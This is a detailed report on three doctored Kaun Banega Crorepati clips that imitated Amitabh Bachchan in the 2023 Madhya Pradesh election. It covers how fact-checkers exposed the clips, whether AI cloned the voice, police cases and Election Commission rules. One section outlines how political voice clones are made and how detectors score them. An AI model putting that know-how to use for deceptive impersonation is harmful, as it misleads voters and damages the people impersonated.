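# The doctored "Kaun Banega Crorepati" clips in the 2023 Madhya Pradesh election

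## The October 2023 clip: what it showed and how it was exposed

In early October 2023, about six weeks before an election in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, accounts linked to the opposition Congress party shared an altered clip of *Kaun Banega Crorepati* (KBC), the Hindi version of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*. In it, the host, the film actor Amitabh Bachchan, seemed to ask which chief minister was known for making false announcements, and a contestant won 20,000 rupees by choosing the state's chief minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan. Bachchan never asked that question; somebody had added a new question graphic and a new voice to a real episode from 2022.

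A doctored clip is real footage that someone has altered, by any method, to mislead. A deepfake is audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is AI-generated speech meant to sound like a particular person. The October clip was certainly doctored, but the fact-checks published that month did not settle whether its imitation of Bachchan was a voice clone.

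### The election and the "announcement" taunt

About 56 million voters in Madhya Pradesh were eligible to elect all 230 members of the state assembly on 17 November 2023. The contest was between Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and Congress. In 2018, Congress had won 114 seats to the BJP's 109, and fewer than 48,000 votes separated the two parties. Kamal Nath of Congress became chief minister, the head of the state government, but lost office in March 2020 when 22 of his party's legislators resigned and defected. Chouhan of the BJP, who had governed from 2005 to 2018, then returned to office.

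By 2023 Chouhan had spent 16 years as chief minister, longer than anyone else in the state's history, and many people called him "Mama" (maternal uncle). But his own party was keeping its distance from him. *Heartland Charged Up For 2023 Thriller* (Gupta, 2023), a *Times of India* report, noted that the BJP was entering a Madhya Pradesh election without a declared candidate for chief minister for the first time in nearly four decades. Amit Shah, the national home minister, had told reporters in August that the party would decide later. Congress had united behind Nath, and NDTV reported a post in which he mocked Chouhan as India's first chief minister who was not the face of his own party's campaign. On Sunday 8 October Chouhan was in the district of Dindori, asking a crowd whether "Mama" should be chief minister again. The earliest post of the clip with a known date is from the same day.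 The next day, the Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, announced the schedule, which brought into force its Model Code of Conduct, the rules for parties, candidates and governments during a campaign.

The insult in the clip was already in use. Nath had been using the word *ghoshna*, Hindi for "announcement", against Chouhan since at least January. At a rally in Harda district on 25 January, he called Chouhan a "ghoshna machine" and accused him of lying, according to NewsDrum's *Kamal Nath dubs MP CM Chouhan as 'speech and announcement-making machine'*. The Free Press Journal's *MP* reports that he repeated "announcement machine" at a Bhopal press conference and added *shilanyas mantri*, "foundation-stone minister", saying Chouhan carried a coconut in his pocket wherever he went, ready for the next ceremony. Nath's complaint was about promises and money.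 Chouhan's government was short of cash, but it had started paying women 1,000 rupees a month under a scheme called Ladli Behna, had raised the sum to 1,250 and was promising 3,000.

The maker of the clip could therefore reuse an existing accusation and use the quiz show to give it a different speaker. Voters expect taunts from an opposition leader like Nath, but Bachchan had no declared side in the race and had hosted all but one of KBC's seasons since 2000. *Kaun Banega Chief Minister* (Gandhi, 2023), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, describes him as a household name and the show as popular among Hindi speakers and heavily dependent on his charisma. Some viewers treat the show as a kind of schooling. A contestant in Outlook India's *'KBC 14' Contestant On Amitabh Bachchan* recalled watching it from outside barbers' shops and at tea stalls, because money was short at home,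 and taking notes on the questions and answers.

The quiz format also made the claim that Chouhan makes false announcements look like fact rather than opinion. A quiz question has a correct answer, which the host confirms and the contestant is paid for knowing. People who shared the clip made this point in their captions. One Facebook caption, which BOOM quoted in its Hindi fact-check, told readers that Chouhan was now "officially" a false-announcement machine at home and abroad. A user on X wrote that "Mama" (Chouhan) was finished, now that KBC had asked the question and a contestant had won 20,000 rupees for the answer. These captions came from partisans and show how they wanted people to take the clip. Nobody appears to have measured how many viewers believed it.

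### The fake question and the real one

BOOM's fact-check of 10 October, *KBC Video Mocking Madhya Pradesh CM Shivraj Singh Chouhan Is Doctored* (Niranjankumar, 2023), gives the fullest description of the clip. The video runs for one minute and 44 seconds. Bachchan appears to read out a question about a chief minister with a reputation for false promises, and four names appear on the screen: Manohar Lal Khattar of Haryana, Chouhan, Yogi Adityanath of Uttar Pradesh and Bhupendra Patel of Gujarat. All four were sitting BJP chief ministers, so any answer would have reflected badly on the party. The contestant picks Chouhan, which is marked correct, and wins 20,000 rupees (roughly 240 US dollars at the time).

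Reports differ on the wording of the insult. Niranjankumar gives it as "announcement minister", as do The Free Press Journal's *Sony TV Clarifies After 'Fabricated' Kaun Banega Crorepati Video* (2023) and India TV's *Kaun Banega Crorepati* (2023). *Channel takes note of 'KBC' video making derogatory remarks against MP CM*, from the news agency IANS, has "Ghoshna Machine". The Hindi sources mostly support "machine". Digiteye India's *Did Kaun Banega Crorepati feature a political question taunting MP’s Shivraj Singh*, the only fact-check that gives the whole question in Hindi, has घोषना मशीन (*ghoshna machine*). Both of the sharers' captions quoted above also say "machine". They come from BOOM's Hindi fact-check, which uses घोषणा मंत्री (*ghoshna mantri*, "announcement minister") for the question and "machine" a sentence later.

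The Congress member Ritu Choudhary also used "minister" in the best-known post of the clip, and the English reports may have taken the word from her. It is an easy slip or pun, since *mantri* (minister) is the second half of *mukhyamantri* (chief minister). The voice in the clip most probably said "machine", the word Nath had been using for months, though the jibe is the same with either word.

The footage came from season 14 of KBC. The contestant was Bhupendra Choudhary, and the real question was his sixth, also for 20,000 rupees. He had to pick which of four films was not about a sportsperson, and he correctly chose *Piku*. The other three are about a badminton player, a runner and a cricketer.

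| | Original episode | Altered clip |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of these films is not about a sportsperson? | Which of these chief ministers is called an announcement machine (or minister) for his false announcements? |
| Option A | *Saina* | Manohar Lal Khattar |
| Option B | *Piku* | Shivraj Singh Chouhan |
| Option C | *Bhaag Milkha Bhaag* | Yogi Adityanath |
| Option D | *Shabaash Mithu* | Bhupendra Patel |
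| Contestant's choice | B, correct | B, correct |
| Prize | 20,000 rupees | 20,000 rupees |
| Host's voice | Bachchan | An imitation of Bachchan |

The maker replaced the graphic showing the question and its options, along with the host's voice reading it. The studio, the people, the prize and the letter of the winning answer stayed the same. Chouhan's name took the place of *Piku* in slot B, so the footage of a contestant choosing B and winning could be used unchanged. The maker probably chose the slot for that reason, though this is a guess. The fact-checkers wrote only about the host's voice and did not address whether the maker had also changed anything Choudhary said aloud.

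Some coverage misdated the footage. India TV placed the clip in season 15, which was on air in October 2023. Digiteye India wrote that season 14 was airing in January 2023, but that is when the show's makers uploaded the episode to YouTube. *Hot Seat Ka Mauka* (2022), an entry in the online television database TheTVDB, dates the broadcast to 10 November 2022, which matches the date that The Tribune's *Contestant Bhupendra Choudhary opens his heart out on KBC 14* gave in advance. The footage was therefore eleven months old when the clip spread.

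### How the fact-checkers exposed it

The fact-checking sites BOOM, Digiteye India and Factly each traced the clip to the same episode. Digiteye India checked it after a reader sent a request on WhatsApp.

The fact-checkers first examined the clip's sound and picture. Niranjankumar thought that the voice reading the question did not sound like Bachchan's, and saw that it did not match his lip movements. Digiteye India found the mismatch at 39 seconds, when the picture cuts to Bachchan. These are good reasons for suspicion but weak proof of tampering, because re-encoding alone can put a video's sound and picture out of sync, and the judgement that a voice sounds wrong is one listener's impression.

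The next step was a reverse image search, in which the user gives a search engine a picture and gets back pages that contain the same or a similar picture. Niranjankumar searched with a single frame from the clip and the show's name in Hindi, and found the full episode on YouTube. Factly's *This video of a KBC contestant giving a wrong answer* (2023) used several frames to find the contestant's name, then searched for the name and found the episode on KBC's official channel. Factly published this fact-check in September and updated it on 10 October to cover the new clip.

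Niranjankumar and Factly both place the start of the borrowed passage at 18 minutes 59 seconds in the original episode, and Digiteye India puts the question at 19:03. In the episode, Bachchan asks about films. Digiteye India also found that Bachchan, the contestant and the contestant's parents, who were in the studio, wear identical clothes in the two videos. The strongest evidence against the clip is that both videos show the same people, in the same clothes, at the same prize level, but with different questions. For the clip to be genuine, the show's makers would have to have replaced an awkward question in their own upload nine months before the row began.

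Niranjankumar then searched Facebook for the contestant's name and found a short video that Choudhary had posted on 9 October. In it, Choudhary says that the clip is edited and that nobody asked him that question, and he gives the real question and his answer. Choudhary grew up near Khurai, in Madhya Pradesh, and worked for a rural development organisation in Gujarat. His real winnings came to 5 million rupees. The Free Press Journal's *Sagar*, a report from his home district, says that on the show he had praised a minister in Chouhan's government for development work in Khurai, and that Chouhan was due to honour him at a public celebration on 26 November. A sceptic might discount his word for that reason, but the footage supports what he says.

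Sony, the channel that broadcasts KBC, disowned the clip on the same day. IANS reported that the state government's public relations department also called the video fake that day, and described it as an attempt to damage Chief Minister Chouhan's image. The department was part of Chouhan's own administration, so its statement adds little to the proof.

### Who shared it

The earliest post with a firm date is Ritu Choudhary's, on X on 8 October. (She shares a surname with the contestant, but no report suggests a connection.) It was probably not the first, since the Free Press Journal and India TV both reported on the afternoon of 9 October that the clip had been going around for "a few days". No published account traces the clip to an original upload.

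In her caption, she asks what sort of question KBC is putting to people and then, in The Free Press Journal's translation, "Is it true that Shivraj Singh ji is the announcement minister?" (*Ji* is a mark of respect.) Neither question asserts anything about Chouhan, so she could say that she had only asked. But the first assumes that KBC had asked the question in the clip, which was false. The wording doesn't show whether she knew that.

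Niranjankumar also found the clip on several Congress accounts on X and on Facebook pages run by fans of the party. Factly reports that two members of the BJP's legal cell in the state filed a complaint against KK Mishra, the head of the Madhya Pradesh Congress's media department, for sharing the clip on X. Mishra told Gandhi in November that the party had no part in making the KBC videos, and that his team, busy with the election, had not seen them.

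## Two more quiz-show clips, and the evidence on AI and authorship

The October clip was the second of three. The first, about a temple complex, was already circulating in early September, and the third, about farm loans, spread around polling day in November. Each made Bachchan appear to ask a question he had never asked, in a way that favored Congress.

### The temple clip and the farm-loan clip

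The September clip concerns Mahakal Lok, a large temple complex in Ujjain dedicated to the Hindu god Shiva. Factly (2023) published a fact-check of it on 7 September, a month before Ritu Choudhary's post. In the clip, Bachchan seems to ask a contestant, Shashwat Goel, which government built the complex. The fact-checking site Alt News lists the options: the governments of Chouhan, Digvijaya Singh, Kamal Nath and Uma Bharti. Goel picks Chouhan's. Bachchan tells him the right answer is Nath's, and Goel misses the show's top prize of 75 million rupees (about 900,000 US dollars).

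Goel did miss that prize, in an episode broadcast on 12 October 2022. The question was which British Army unit received the motto "Primus in Indis" for being the first to serve in India. He chose option A, the 41st (Welsh) Regiment of Foot, when the answer was D, the 39th, and went home with 7.5 million rupees. The fake has Chouhan's government in slot A, so the footage of Goel choosing A and losing still fitted. This makes it likelier that the maker of the October clip put Chouhan in slot B for the same reason. The Goel footage fitted less closely, though, because Nath's government was in slot C and the real answer was D, so the maker of that clip must also have changed or cut the moment when the host reveals the answer.

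The captions stated the political message. Chowdhury (2023), in *Video Of KBC Contestant Wrongly Answering Question On Mahakal Lok Is Morphed*, a fact-check for BOOM, quotes an X post saying that the man had lost a fortune because of BJP propaganda and that Nath had built the complex as chief minister. In the October clip, by contrast, a contestant wins money by agreeing with Congress. Chowdhury and Alt News showed that KBC never asked the question, but did not address which government deserved the credit for Mahakal Lok.

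One X user's post of the temple clip had almost 600,000 views by 21 November, according to Gandhi. It was still up, although commenters had pointed out that the video was fake. The view count seems to be the only published figure for the reach of any of the three clips. It leaves out people who saw the clip elsewhere and doesn't show how many viewers were voters in Madhya Pradesh.

The third clip uses newer footage, from season 15. The Quint's *Edited Clip Shared To Claim KBC Asked Question* dates the episode to 5 October 2023, and Das (2023), in *Edited Video Of KBC Question On Farm Loan Waiver*, matched the clip to a video that Sony put on YouTube on 6 November. In the edited clip, Bachchan seems to ask, for 40,000 rupees, how many farmers benefited from the farm loan waiver of the Nath government, which was formed in 2018. The contestant, Rahul Kumar (The Quint has "Rohit"), answers 2.7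 million, the highest option, and wins. In the real episode, Bachchan showed him a map of Gujarat and Karnataka and asked which statement about the two states was untrue. Kumar correctly picked the statement that the river Hooghly flows through them.

The fake host goes further in this clip than in the other two, coming close to an endorsement. Factly's *No question was asked about the loan waiver scheme of Madhya Pradesh* reports that after the answer he remarks that Nath's government waived those loans during its 15 months in power and that Chouhan's government then stopped the scheme. The people sharing the clip used this as an endorsement. According to the caption Das quotes, "Amitabh" said Shivraj had stopped the waivers. The caption opens with "Viral Video" between asterisks, which make text bold on WhatsApp, so somebody may have copied it from a WhatsApp message.

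The farm-loan clip probably came too late to matter much. Das published on polling day, 17 November, and The Quint wrote three days later that the clip had gone viral shortly after voting ended.

### Did AI make Bachchan's voice?

Listeners disagreed about how good the imitation was. Niranjankumar wrote for BOOM in October that the voice in the "announcement" clip did not sound like Bachchan, and Alt News had already said that his voice in the temple clip "sounds completely different". But in late November Gandhi, also writing for BOOM, called the voiceover in the three clips "almost identical" to Bachchan's and said that the makers had used fairly advanced tools, "possibly even AI".

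The farm-loan clip may simply have had a better voice than the first two, or Gandhi may have judged it generously because she was contrasting the clips with fakes made by just cutting a video at different points. All of these judgements were made by ear, and even the most favourable is qualified with "possibly".

The other clues also don't show whether the voice was cloned or mimicked. Chowdhury noticed that in the temple clip the background sound changes along with the voice as soon as Bachchan begins the question, and that at 18 seconds he can be heard while his mouth is still. So somebody laid a new soundtrack over that passage, which an editor could do as easily with a mimic's recording as with a voice clone. In its second statement, on 17 November, Sony said the makers had faked the voices of "the host and contestants", whereas in October it had mentioned only the host. But few viewers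 know what a contestant sounds like, so almost any male voice could have passed for one.

Several news outlets nevertheless presented KBC clips as the work of AI:

| Outlet | Which clip | How it describes the clip | Test of the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook Business, November 2023 | Does not specify | Deepfakes generated with AI | None reported |
| The Quint, feature on the state elections | Farm loans | Product of voice-cloning apps | None reported |
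| South China Morning Post, March 2024 | Farm loans | Doctored, listed among uses of AI | None reported |

Outlook Business' *Deepfake Elections* draws on interviews with almost a dozen people at political consultancies, but quotes none of them on the KBC clips. The Quint's fact-check of 20 November had described the farm-loan clip only as "edited". Its longer feature, *Spread Disinformation, Form Narratives*, attributes the voice to cloning apps, on the evidence that The Quint's own staff made similar videos in a few minutes with free tools. This shows that cloning was easy, but not that anyone cloned the voice in this case.

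The same feature reports one test, which readers could mistake for a test of the KBC clip. The Quint ran "Kamal Nath's altered video" through Deepware, a deepfake scanner, and got an inconclusive split, with two results for a deepfake and two against. The phrase most likely refers to another video in the article, in which Nath himself seems to promise to reconsider a constitutional change on Kashmir.

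By the following spring, articles were applying the AI label without even this much support. The South China Morning Post's *India’s politics becomes an AI arms race as deepfakes threaten elections* describes the farm-loan clip and then moves on to "other uses of AI" in the state elections. *Techno Turbulence*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada, calls the clip a deepfake and cites the South China Morning Post in the same passage.

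Nobody appears to have published a forensic test of the audio in any of the three clips, probably because the fact-checkers didn't need one. Sam Gregory of the nonprofit Witness explained in a WIRED article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 668*, that a checker can compare a manipulated video with the original, but an audio-only fake often has no original to find. Finding the real KBC episode discredited the clip as evidence about Chouhan, however the voice had been made. A later KBC fake, in which the comedian Samay Raina seems to tell a joke in front of Bachchan, was tested. The Quint reported that the detection firm Contrails.ai found signs of voice cloning or conversion, and of software that had matched the lips to the new words.

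### How a voice clone works, and what a detector measures

Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes political deepfakes for a living, explained voice cloning to Baghel (2023) for another BOOM article, *Madhya Pradesh Polls*. The maker first collects recordings of the target and removes background noise, silences and stammers. Software then trains a model on the cleaned speech until the model can reproduce the person's pitch and manner. Jadoun said this had once needed a lot of training but now took a day or two with free open-source tools.

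The trained model can work in two ways. With text-to-speech, the maker types a sentence and the model reads it out, which leaves little control over emphasis and pauses. With speech-to-speech, somebody performs the sentence and the software changes the voice into the target's while keeping the delivery. A clip made the second way could involve both a mimic and AI, since a good mimic could supply the performance and a model could finish the likeness. In either case, the maker then lays the sound over existing footage. Jadoun said matching the lips to the sound was still hard in 2023, and none of the videos Baghel showed him had attempted it.

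A television host is an easy target for voice cloning. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes the same attack on a newsreader, for whom plenty of clean studio speech is freely available, and notes that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs suggests at least 30 minutes of source material. It also cites a 2023 case in which unknown people cloned the newsreaders of Germany's *Tagesschau* to spread falsehoods about Ukraine and Covid-19. Bachchan had been asking quiz questions on television for more than two decades, so the maker of a KBC clip would have had far more than 30 minutes of speech to work with, in the right tone of voice.

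An audio detector is usually a classifier. Its developers train it on many recordings labelled as human or synthetic, and it learns statistical differences between the two groups, often in fine details that a listener would miss. It then scores a new recording by how closely it resembles the synthetic group. The score is a probability and depends on the training examples, so a detector may miss the output of a cloning tool that wasn't represented in them. A detector also estimates only whether a voice is synthetic, while people often want to know whether the recording is fake. If a mimic impersonates Bachchan, a reliable detector should classify the recording as human speech. Whether the voice in the KBC clips was a mimic's or synthetic is in dispute, so a test could have been informative if somebody had a good enough copy. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has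 said that noise, such as that of a bad phone line, can easily hide the traces of synthesis.

### The four videos that experts did test

Lyu said this to Rebelo (2024), in *AI Voice Clones Used To Spread Disinformation In Madhya Pradesh 2023 Polls*, an investigation for Decode, BOOM's section for longer reporting. The investigation contains the best forensic evidence from this election, but that evidence concerns four other videos, three of Chouhan and one of Nath. None was a KBC clip, and the test did not include Bachchan's voice.

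The four videos combined old footage of the two politicians with new speech in Hindi. In the Chouhan videos, he sounded unsure that the BJP would return to power. In the Nath video, which also led to a police case, he seemed to say that he would cancel the Ladli Behna payments to women. Baghel had traced that footage to a rally where Nath was talking about development in Chhindwara. Baghel also found the source of a video in which Chouhan seemed to concede defeat. It was a silent recording of a June 2023 meeting about a fire in a government building.

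Rebelo sent the four videos to two sets of experts. Lyu's team ran two detection algorithms, one of its own and one built by another group, and both classified the audio as AI-generated "with significant confidence". Loccus.ai, a Barcelona company with its own detection tool, judged all four very likely to be AI-generated. Lyu added that, by his team's method, the audio shared many statistical similarities with output from ElevenLabs' text-to-speech system. ElevenLabs had not responded to Rebelo by publication.

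Agreement among three detectors is good evidence, better than anything available for the KBC clips. It would be stronger with the scores, the detectors' error rates on Hindi speech, and results for some genuine recordings of Chouhan and Nath, none of which Rebelo gives. The resemblance to ElevenLabs' output is weaker evidence, because other tools may leave similar traces. It also seems to conflict with what Jadoun told Baghel in November, after watching a set of videos that overlapped with Rebelo's. He said that all were voice clones, but that the makers had used speech-to-speech for every one rather than text-to-speech. Jadoun was judging by ear and eye, so Lyu's measurement deserves more weight on the method. The two agree on the main point, that the voices came from AI.

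This result is some evidence that the KBC clips were cloned too, since it shows that people faking political audio in Madhya Pradesh that autumn had cloning tools and used them on Hindi speakers. But Rebelo describes the faked voices of Chouhan and Nath as nearly identical to the real ones and impossible to tell apart by listening, whereas two of the people who checked the earlier KBC clips heard at once that something was off. A cruder cloning tool or a human mimic would explain that equally well. Voice cloning is therefore still only a guess for the KBC clips, though a reasonable one, especially for the farm-loan clip.

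### Who made the clips, and for whom

The evidence on who posted the clips is fairly good. Ritu Choudhary and the other Congress accounts shared the October clip. Chowdhury found the temple clip on the Facebook page of Satna Congress, named after a district in the state. According to its caption, the contestant had lost 65 million rupees through "blind devotion", a stock taunt against BJP supporters. Gandhi found the same clip on the page of a Facebook user who described himself on his profile as a delegate of the Madhya Pradesh Congress. Other posts came from supporters with no stated office, one of whom later deleted his post, according to Alt News.

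None of this evidence identifies who made the clips. All three combine a new graphic and a new voice with footage whose outcome suits the fake question. Gandhi also came across advertisements for the streaming services Hotstar and Amazon Prime, and a clip from the reality show *Bigg Boss*, all with fake voiceovers in favour of Nath. A single person or group could have made all of this material. Several people could also have copied an idea that had worked, since the temple clip was public for a month before the October clip appeared.

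When Mishra denied that the party had directed the videos, he also said his media team had not seen them. That is hard to accept if the BJP's lawyers were right that he had shared the October clip himself, but they were his opponents, and sharing a clip doesn't show that he commissioned it. Abhishek Sharma, who ran the BJP's social media in the state, told Baghel that the Congress "IT cell", its online campaign team, had made and spread the fake videos of Chouhan, arguing that nobody else had a reason to. Sharma was speaking of the politician videos, and every Congress supporter had the same motive, so it doesn't show that the party's staff were responsible. Abhay Tiwari, who ran the Congress social media campaign, refused to comment.

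A party could also have commissioned the clips without making them. The consultants who spoke anonymously to Outlook Business said that parties hire outside agencies, whose work often includes deepfakes. They said the agencies release these mainly in WhatsApp groups, and that posts on X and Instagram follow. In rural areas, control of a group with 250 members from one constituency cost about 5,000 rupees. If the KBC clips spread that way, Mishra's denial of involvement could be true of his own office even if somebody else in the campaign paid for them. No published account identifies an agency, a payment or an instruction, and none of the consultants said they had made the clips.

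## Complaints, police cases and the Election Commission

Fact-checkers could prove that the clips were fake, but finding the first uploader would have required account records that platforms normally give only to police or a court. No published report shows that anyone obtained them. The known responses to the October clip are Sony's statements, a denial from the state government and a complaint from two BJP lawyers. The outcome of the complaint is unknown.

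### The denials

Sony published its first statement on 9 October, the day after Ritu Choudhary's post. In the statement, which the Free Press Journal printed, the channel condemned the clip as misinformation, asked viewers not to share unverified content and said it was "actively addressing this matter with the cybercrime cell", a police unit for online offences. Sony did not say which police force it had approached or whether it had filed a formal complaint, and there appear to be no reports of a resulting case.

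IANS reported a denial from the state's public relations department alongside Sony's. The department said the video was fake and that its makers wanted to tarnish the chief minister's image. The Model Code of Conduct, which had just come into force, bars governments from using official machinery to help the ruling party. Telling the public that a video is fake is ordinary government work, but the claim about its makers' motives was closer to campaigning. No report suggests that Congress objected.

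Sony issued its second statement on 17 November, after BOOM had contacted the channel for Gandhi's article. That was polling day, so few voters can have seen the statement before they voted.

### The BJP complaint

The evidence that the BJP complained about the October clip is a single sentence in Factly's 10 October update about KK Mishra's post on X. Factly names the complainants as Ashok Vishwakarma, co-convenor of the party's legal cell in the state, and Rahul Srivastava, a member, but doesn't say whether they went to the police, the Election Commission or someone else. No other Hindi or English outlet seems to have mentioned the complaint or its outcome, or to have reported any complaint to the Commission about the clip.

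Later that month the BJP's legal cell did get the police to open a case, but over other material. The Free Press Journal's *MP POLL 2023* (2023), published on 21 October, reports that the crime branch in Indore, the state's largest city, had acted the day before on a complaint from Govind Singh Bais, who handled social media for the cell. Bais had seen a post by an Instagram account called MP Express 2023 that showed a photo of Kailash Vijayvargiya, a senior BJP leader and candidate in Indore, with an insulting remark. The complaint also covered content about Chouhan, but the report does not mention the quiz show, and the complainant, account and platform all differ from those in Factly's sentence.

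Another of the cell's complaints concerned a television battle scene from the Ramayana, the Hindu epic, edited to show Vijayvargiya as the demon king Ravan and his Congress rival as Lord Ram. A man had shared it in a WhatsApp group. The Free Press Journal (2023) reported that police recorded this as a non-cognisable offence, which they can't investigate without a magistrate's permission.

So the BJP's lawyers were watching social media closely, and police in Indore were willing to act on slighter material than a forged television broadcast. That makes the lack of news about the complaint against Mishra a little surprising. Perhaps nobody acted on it, or somebody did and no journalist reported it. A Free Press Journal overview of the campaign's fake videos, published shortly before the vote, weakly supports the first explanation. It reports a police case over a fake video of Kamal Nath, but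 only denials from Sony and the state government over the October clip. However, the article was a roundup, and its writer may not have looked for a case.

### The cases police did open

| What the complaint was about | Who complained | What police did |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of Vijayvargiya on Instagram, with a remark | BJP legal cell | Opened a case on 20 October |
| Vijayvargiya as Ravan | BJP legal cell | Recorded a non-cognisable offence in October |
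| Nath promising to stop the Ladli Behna payments | A Congress state secretary | Opened a case on 30 October |
| Fabricated videos of Vijayvargiya and a Congress candidate, Satyanarayan Patel | Not stated | Opened a case, date not stated |
| Modi's speeches, edited together | An Indore resident | Opened a case on or after 17 November |
| Videos of Vijayvargiya and Digvijaya Singh, a former chief minister | An Indore resident | Opened a case on 26 November |

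The Nath video is the closest comparison with the October clip because it also made a famous man appear to say things he hadn't said. Experts later judged its audio to be AI-generated. Editorji's *MP polls* reports that the complainant, Rakesh Singh Yadav, told police that somebody had sent the video to three WhatsApp groups from a particular mobile number on 29 October. The next day, police opened a case against the number's owner by registering a first information report (FIR), the document that starts a criminal case in India. The FIR cited three sections of the Indian Penal Code, none of which requires the use of AI: 469 (forgery intended to harm a reputation), 504 (insult intended to provoke a breach of the peace) and 505(2) (statements conducing to public mischief).

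Section 469 also seems to fit the maker of the October clip reasonably well, since that person forged part of a broadcast to make Chouhan look dishonest. It is a much weaker fit for people who just shared the clip, and they are the only people anyone has identified. The police in the Nath case had a phone number to start from. The two BJP lawyers had the name of a prominent man who, they said, had shared the clip, which may be a worse lead for finding its maker.

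The phone number doesn't seem to have helped police identify a suspect. The Quint reported in late November that the state's police had registered at least four FIRs over manipulated videos that month, and that the suspects in all of them were unknown and at large. It counts the Nath case among the four, although Editorji dates that case to the end of October. Two of the four cases came after polling had closed on 17 November. The Modi video appeared in a WhatsApp group at about 9:20 that night, and the last case began nine days later.

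Every case in the table that lists a police station, a crime branch or a complainant's home is linked to Indore. The local crime branch may have been keen to pursue these cases, or reporters may just have been looking there. Nobody has reported where Vishwakarma and Srivastava filed their complaint. If they filed it in Bhopal, the state capital, it could have drawn less attention for that reason alone.

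An Indore crime branch official told The Quint that the police were "lagging behind in the software to detect deepfake videos" and were comparing suspect videos with the originals instead. He also said people working through the darknet charged up to 100,000 rupees (about 1,200 dollars) for a one-minute deepfake. Detection software would have made little difference for the October clip, which fact-checkers had exposed by the same kind of comparison. Better software would not have identified the maker either, because police would have had to trace accounts and phone numbers back through a chain of shares.

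The police also used "AI" loosely. The complainant in the Modi case said somebody had made a new video by editing different speeches together, which does not require AI. The officer in charge of the police station told reporters that somebody had used AI tools, though both accounts could be true.

### What the Election Commission could reach in 2023

Choudhary posted the clip one day before the Model Code came into force. The Commission enforces the Code, which is not a statute, mainly through reprimands and temporary bans on campaigning. Under one provision that fits the clip well, parties and candidates are to avoid criticising opponents on the basis of unverified allegations or distortion. The Election Commission of India's *General Election to Legislative Assemblies* (2023), the press note that announced the election on 9 October, extended the Code to anything parties and candidates posted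 online.

A candidate or official party account that posted the clip after that date would therefore have been open to action, but an ordinary supporter would not, because the Code doesn't bind voters. The Commission only "requests" parties and candidates to make sure their supporters don't spread fake news, and the press note mentions no penalty for a party that does nothing.

It is less clear whether posts by party members and officials counted as party posts. Mishra ran the state party's media department, so the Commission could plausibly have treated his post as one. That would have been harder to justify for Choudhary, whom the reports describe only as a member of Congress. Her post was also a day early, and the press note does not mention older posts that stay online. Factly does not give a date for Mishra's post.

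Finding and removing such posts was mainly the job of the Media Certification and Monitoring Committees, which the Commission has in every district and at state level. They approve political advertisements in advance, including those on social media, and in 2023 they also had to keep a "strict watch" on posts. Advance approval couldn't have stopped the October clip, because it applies only to political advertisements. *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024), the Commission's training slides for election officials, doesn't count ordinary videos and comments as these, even when a party or candidate uploads them.

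The remaining option is to have a clip removed after it is posted, and the slides describe a long process for this. They date from August 2024, so practice may have differed a little in 2023. A district committee that spots a violation reports it to the state's chief electoral officer, whose staff pass it to the Commission in Delhi, and only the Commission's officers contact the platform. Each request must name the clause that the post violates, and a clip in a regional language needs an English transcript. X, Google, Facebook, WhatsApp and others had promised in a voluntary 2019 code to handle the Commission's requests quickly.

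The requirement to name a clause is probably the main obstacle to acting on a supporter's post. The Code doesn't apply to supporters, and they can't violate the Commission's plea to parties about fake news. Officials would have had to rely on another law, such as the forgery section in the Nath case, which usually means going to the police.

The Commission also seems to have had a different kind of falsehood in mind, one about how an election is run. The slides give two examples of fake news: a video claiming that voting machines had been found in a party leader's car, and a rumour that Indians living abroad could vote online. Officials had an FIR filed over the rumour. The slides include nothing comparable for a false attack on a politician, which the politician's own party can be expected to rebut.

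Members of the public could report breaches of the Code through cVIGIL, a phone app designed to provide a status report within 100 minutes. Users take a photo or video, the app adds the location, and officials drive there. This suits illegal posters or cash handouts, but it is not much use against a clip on X, because there is no physical location for officials to visit. The Commission also ran a general complaints portal.

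A stricter law might have applied to the farm-loan clip, which was circulating on polling day. Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act bans the display of "election matter" on television or similar apparatus in the 48 hours before polls close. A breach carries up to two years in prison. The Commission reads "election matter" as anything in electronic media that is meant to influence the result. It does not matter whether the material is true, who made it or how. A court would have to decide whether a phone screen counts as "similar apparatus", and no report suggests that anybody raised the question over this clip.

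### The rules since 2024

The Commission tightened its rules for parties on 6 May 2024, during a national election in which doctored videos of Amit Shah and film stars had spread. The Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) directs parties not to publish deepfakes or any information that is "patently false, untrue or misleading in nature". A party must remove such content within three hours of being notified and warn the member responsible. These rules would have covered the October clip on an official Congress account, whether the voice was computer-generated or a mimic's. They add no restrictions on fan pages or unaffiliated supporters.

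The Commission issued an advisory on labelling AI-generated campaign content on 16 January 2025 and a more detailed one that October. The main requirement, quoted in Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*, is that any synthetic or AI-altered image, audio or video in a campaign must carry a clear label covering at least 10 per cent of the visible area, or the first 10 per cent of an audio recording. The metadata or caption must also name whoever generated it. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) adds that parties must keep internal records of their AI material, and that the advisory applies to all general elections and by-elections until further orders.

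Anyone who wanted viewers to believe that KBC had really asked about Chouhan would have left out such a label. The Commission could cite the missing label as a breach, but only if the clip was synthetic or AI-altered, which nobody has established for the October clip. Other parts of the advisory don't depend on this. The Deccan Herald reports that it also covers "misinformation, or manipulated content" on official party accounts, with the same three-hour limit, and bans unlawful content that misrepresents a person's voice without consent in a way likely to mislead voters. The voice rule could therefore cover a human mimic as well as AI.

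On 10 February 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology notified amendments to its Information Technology Rules of 2021 that put duties on platforms. They took effect on 20 February. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, platforms must label synthetic material, record where it came from and remove unlawful content within three hours of a valid flag. The flag has to come from a court or a competent authority, so a complaint from a party worker doesn't trigger the deadline. *What has government laid down on AI labelling?*, an explainer from 2026, notes that the shorter removal times apply to all content, whether or not AI made it.

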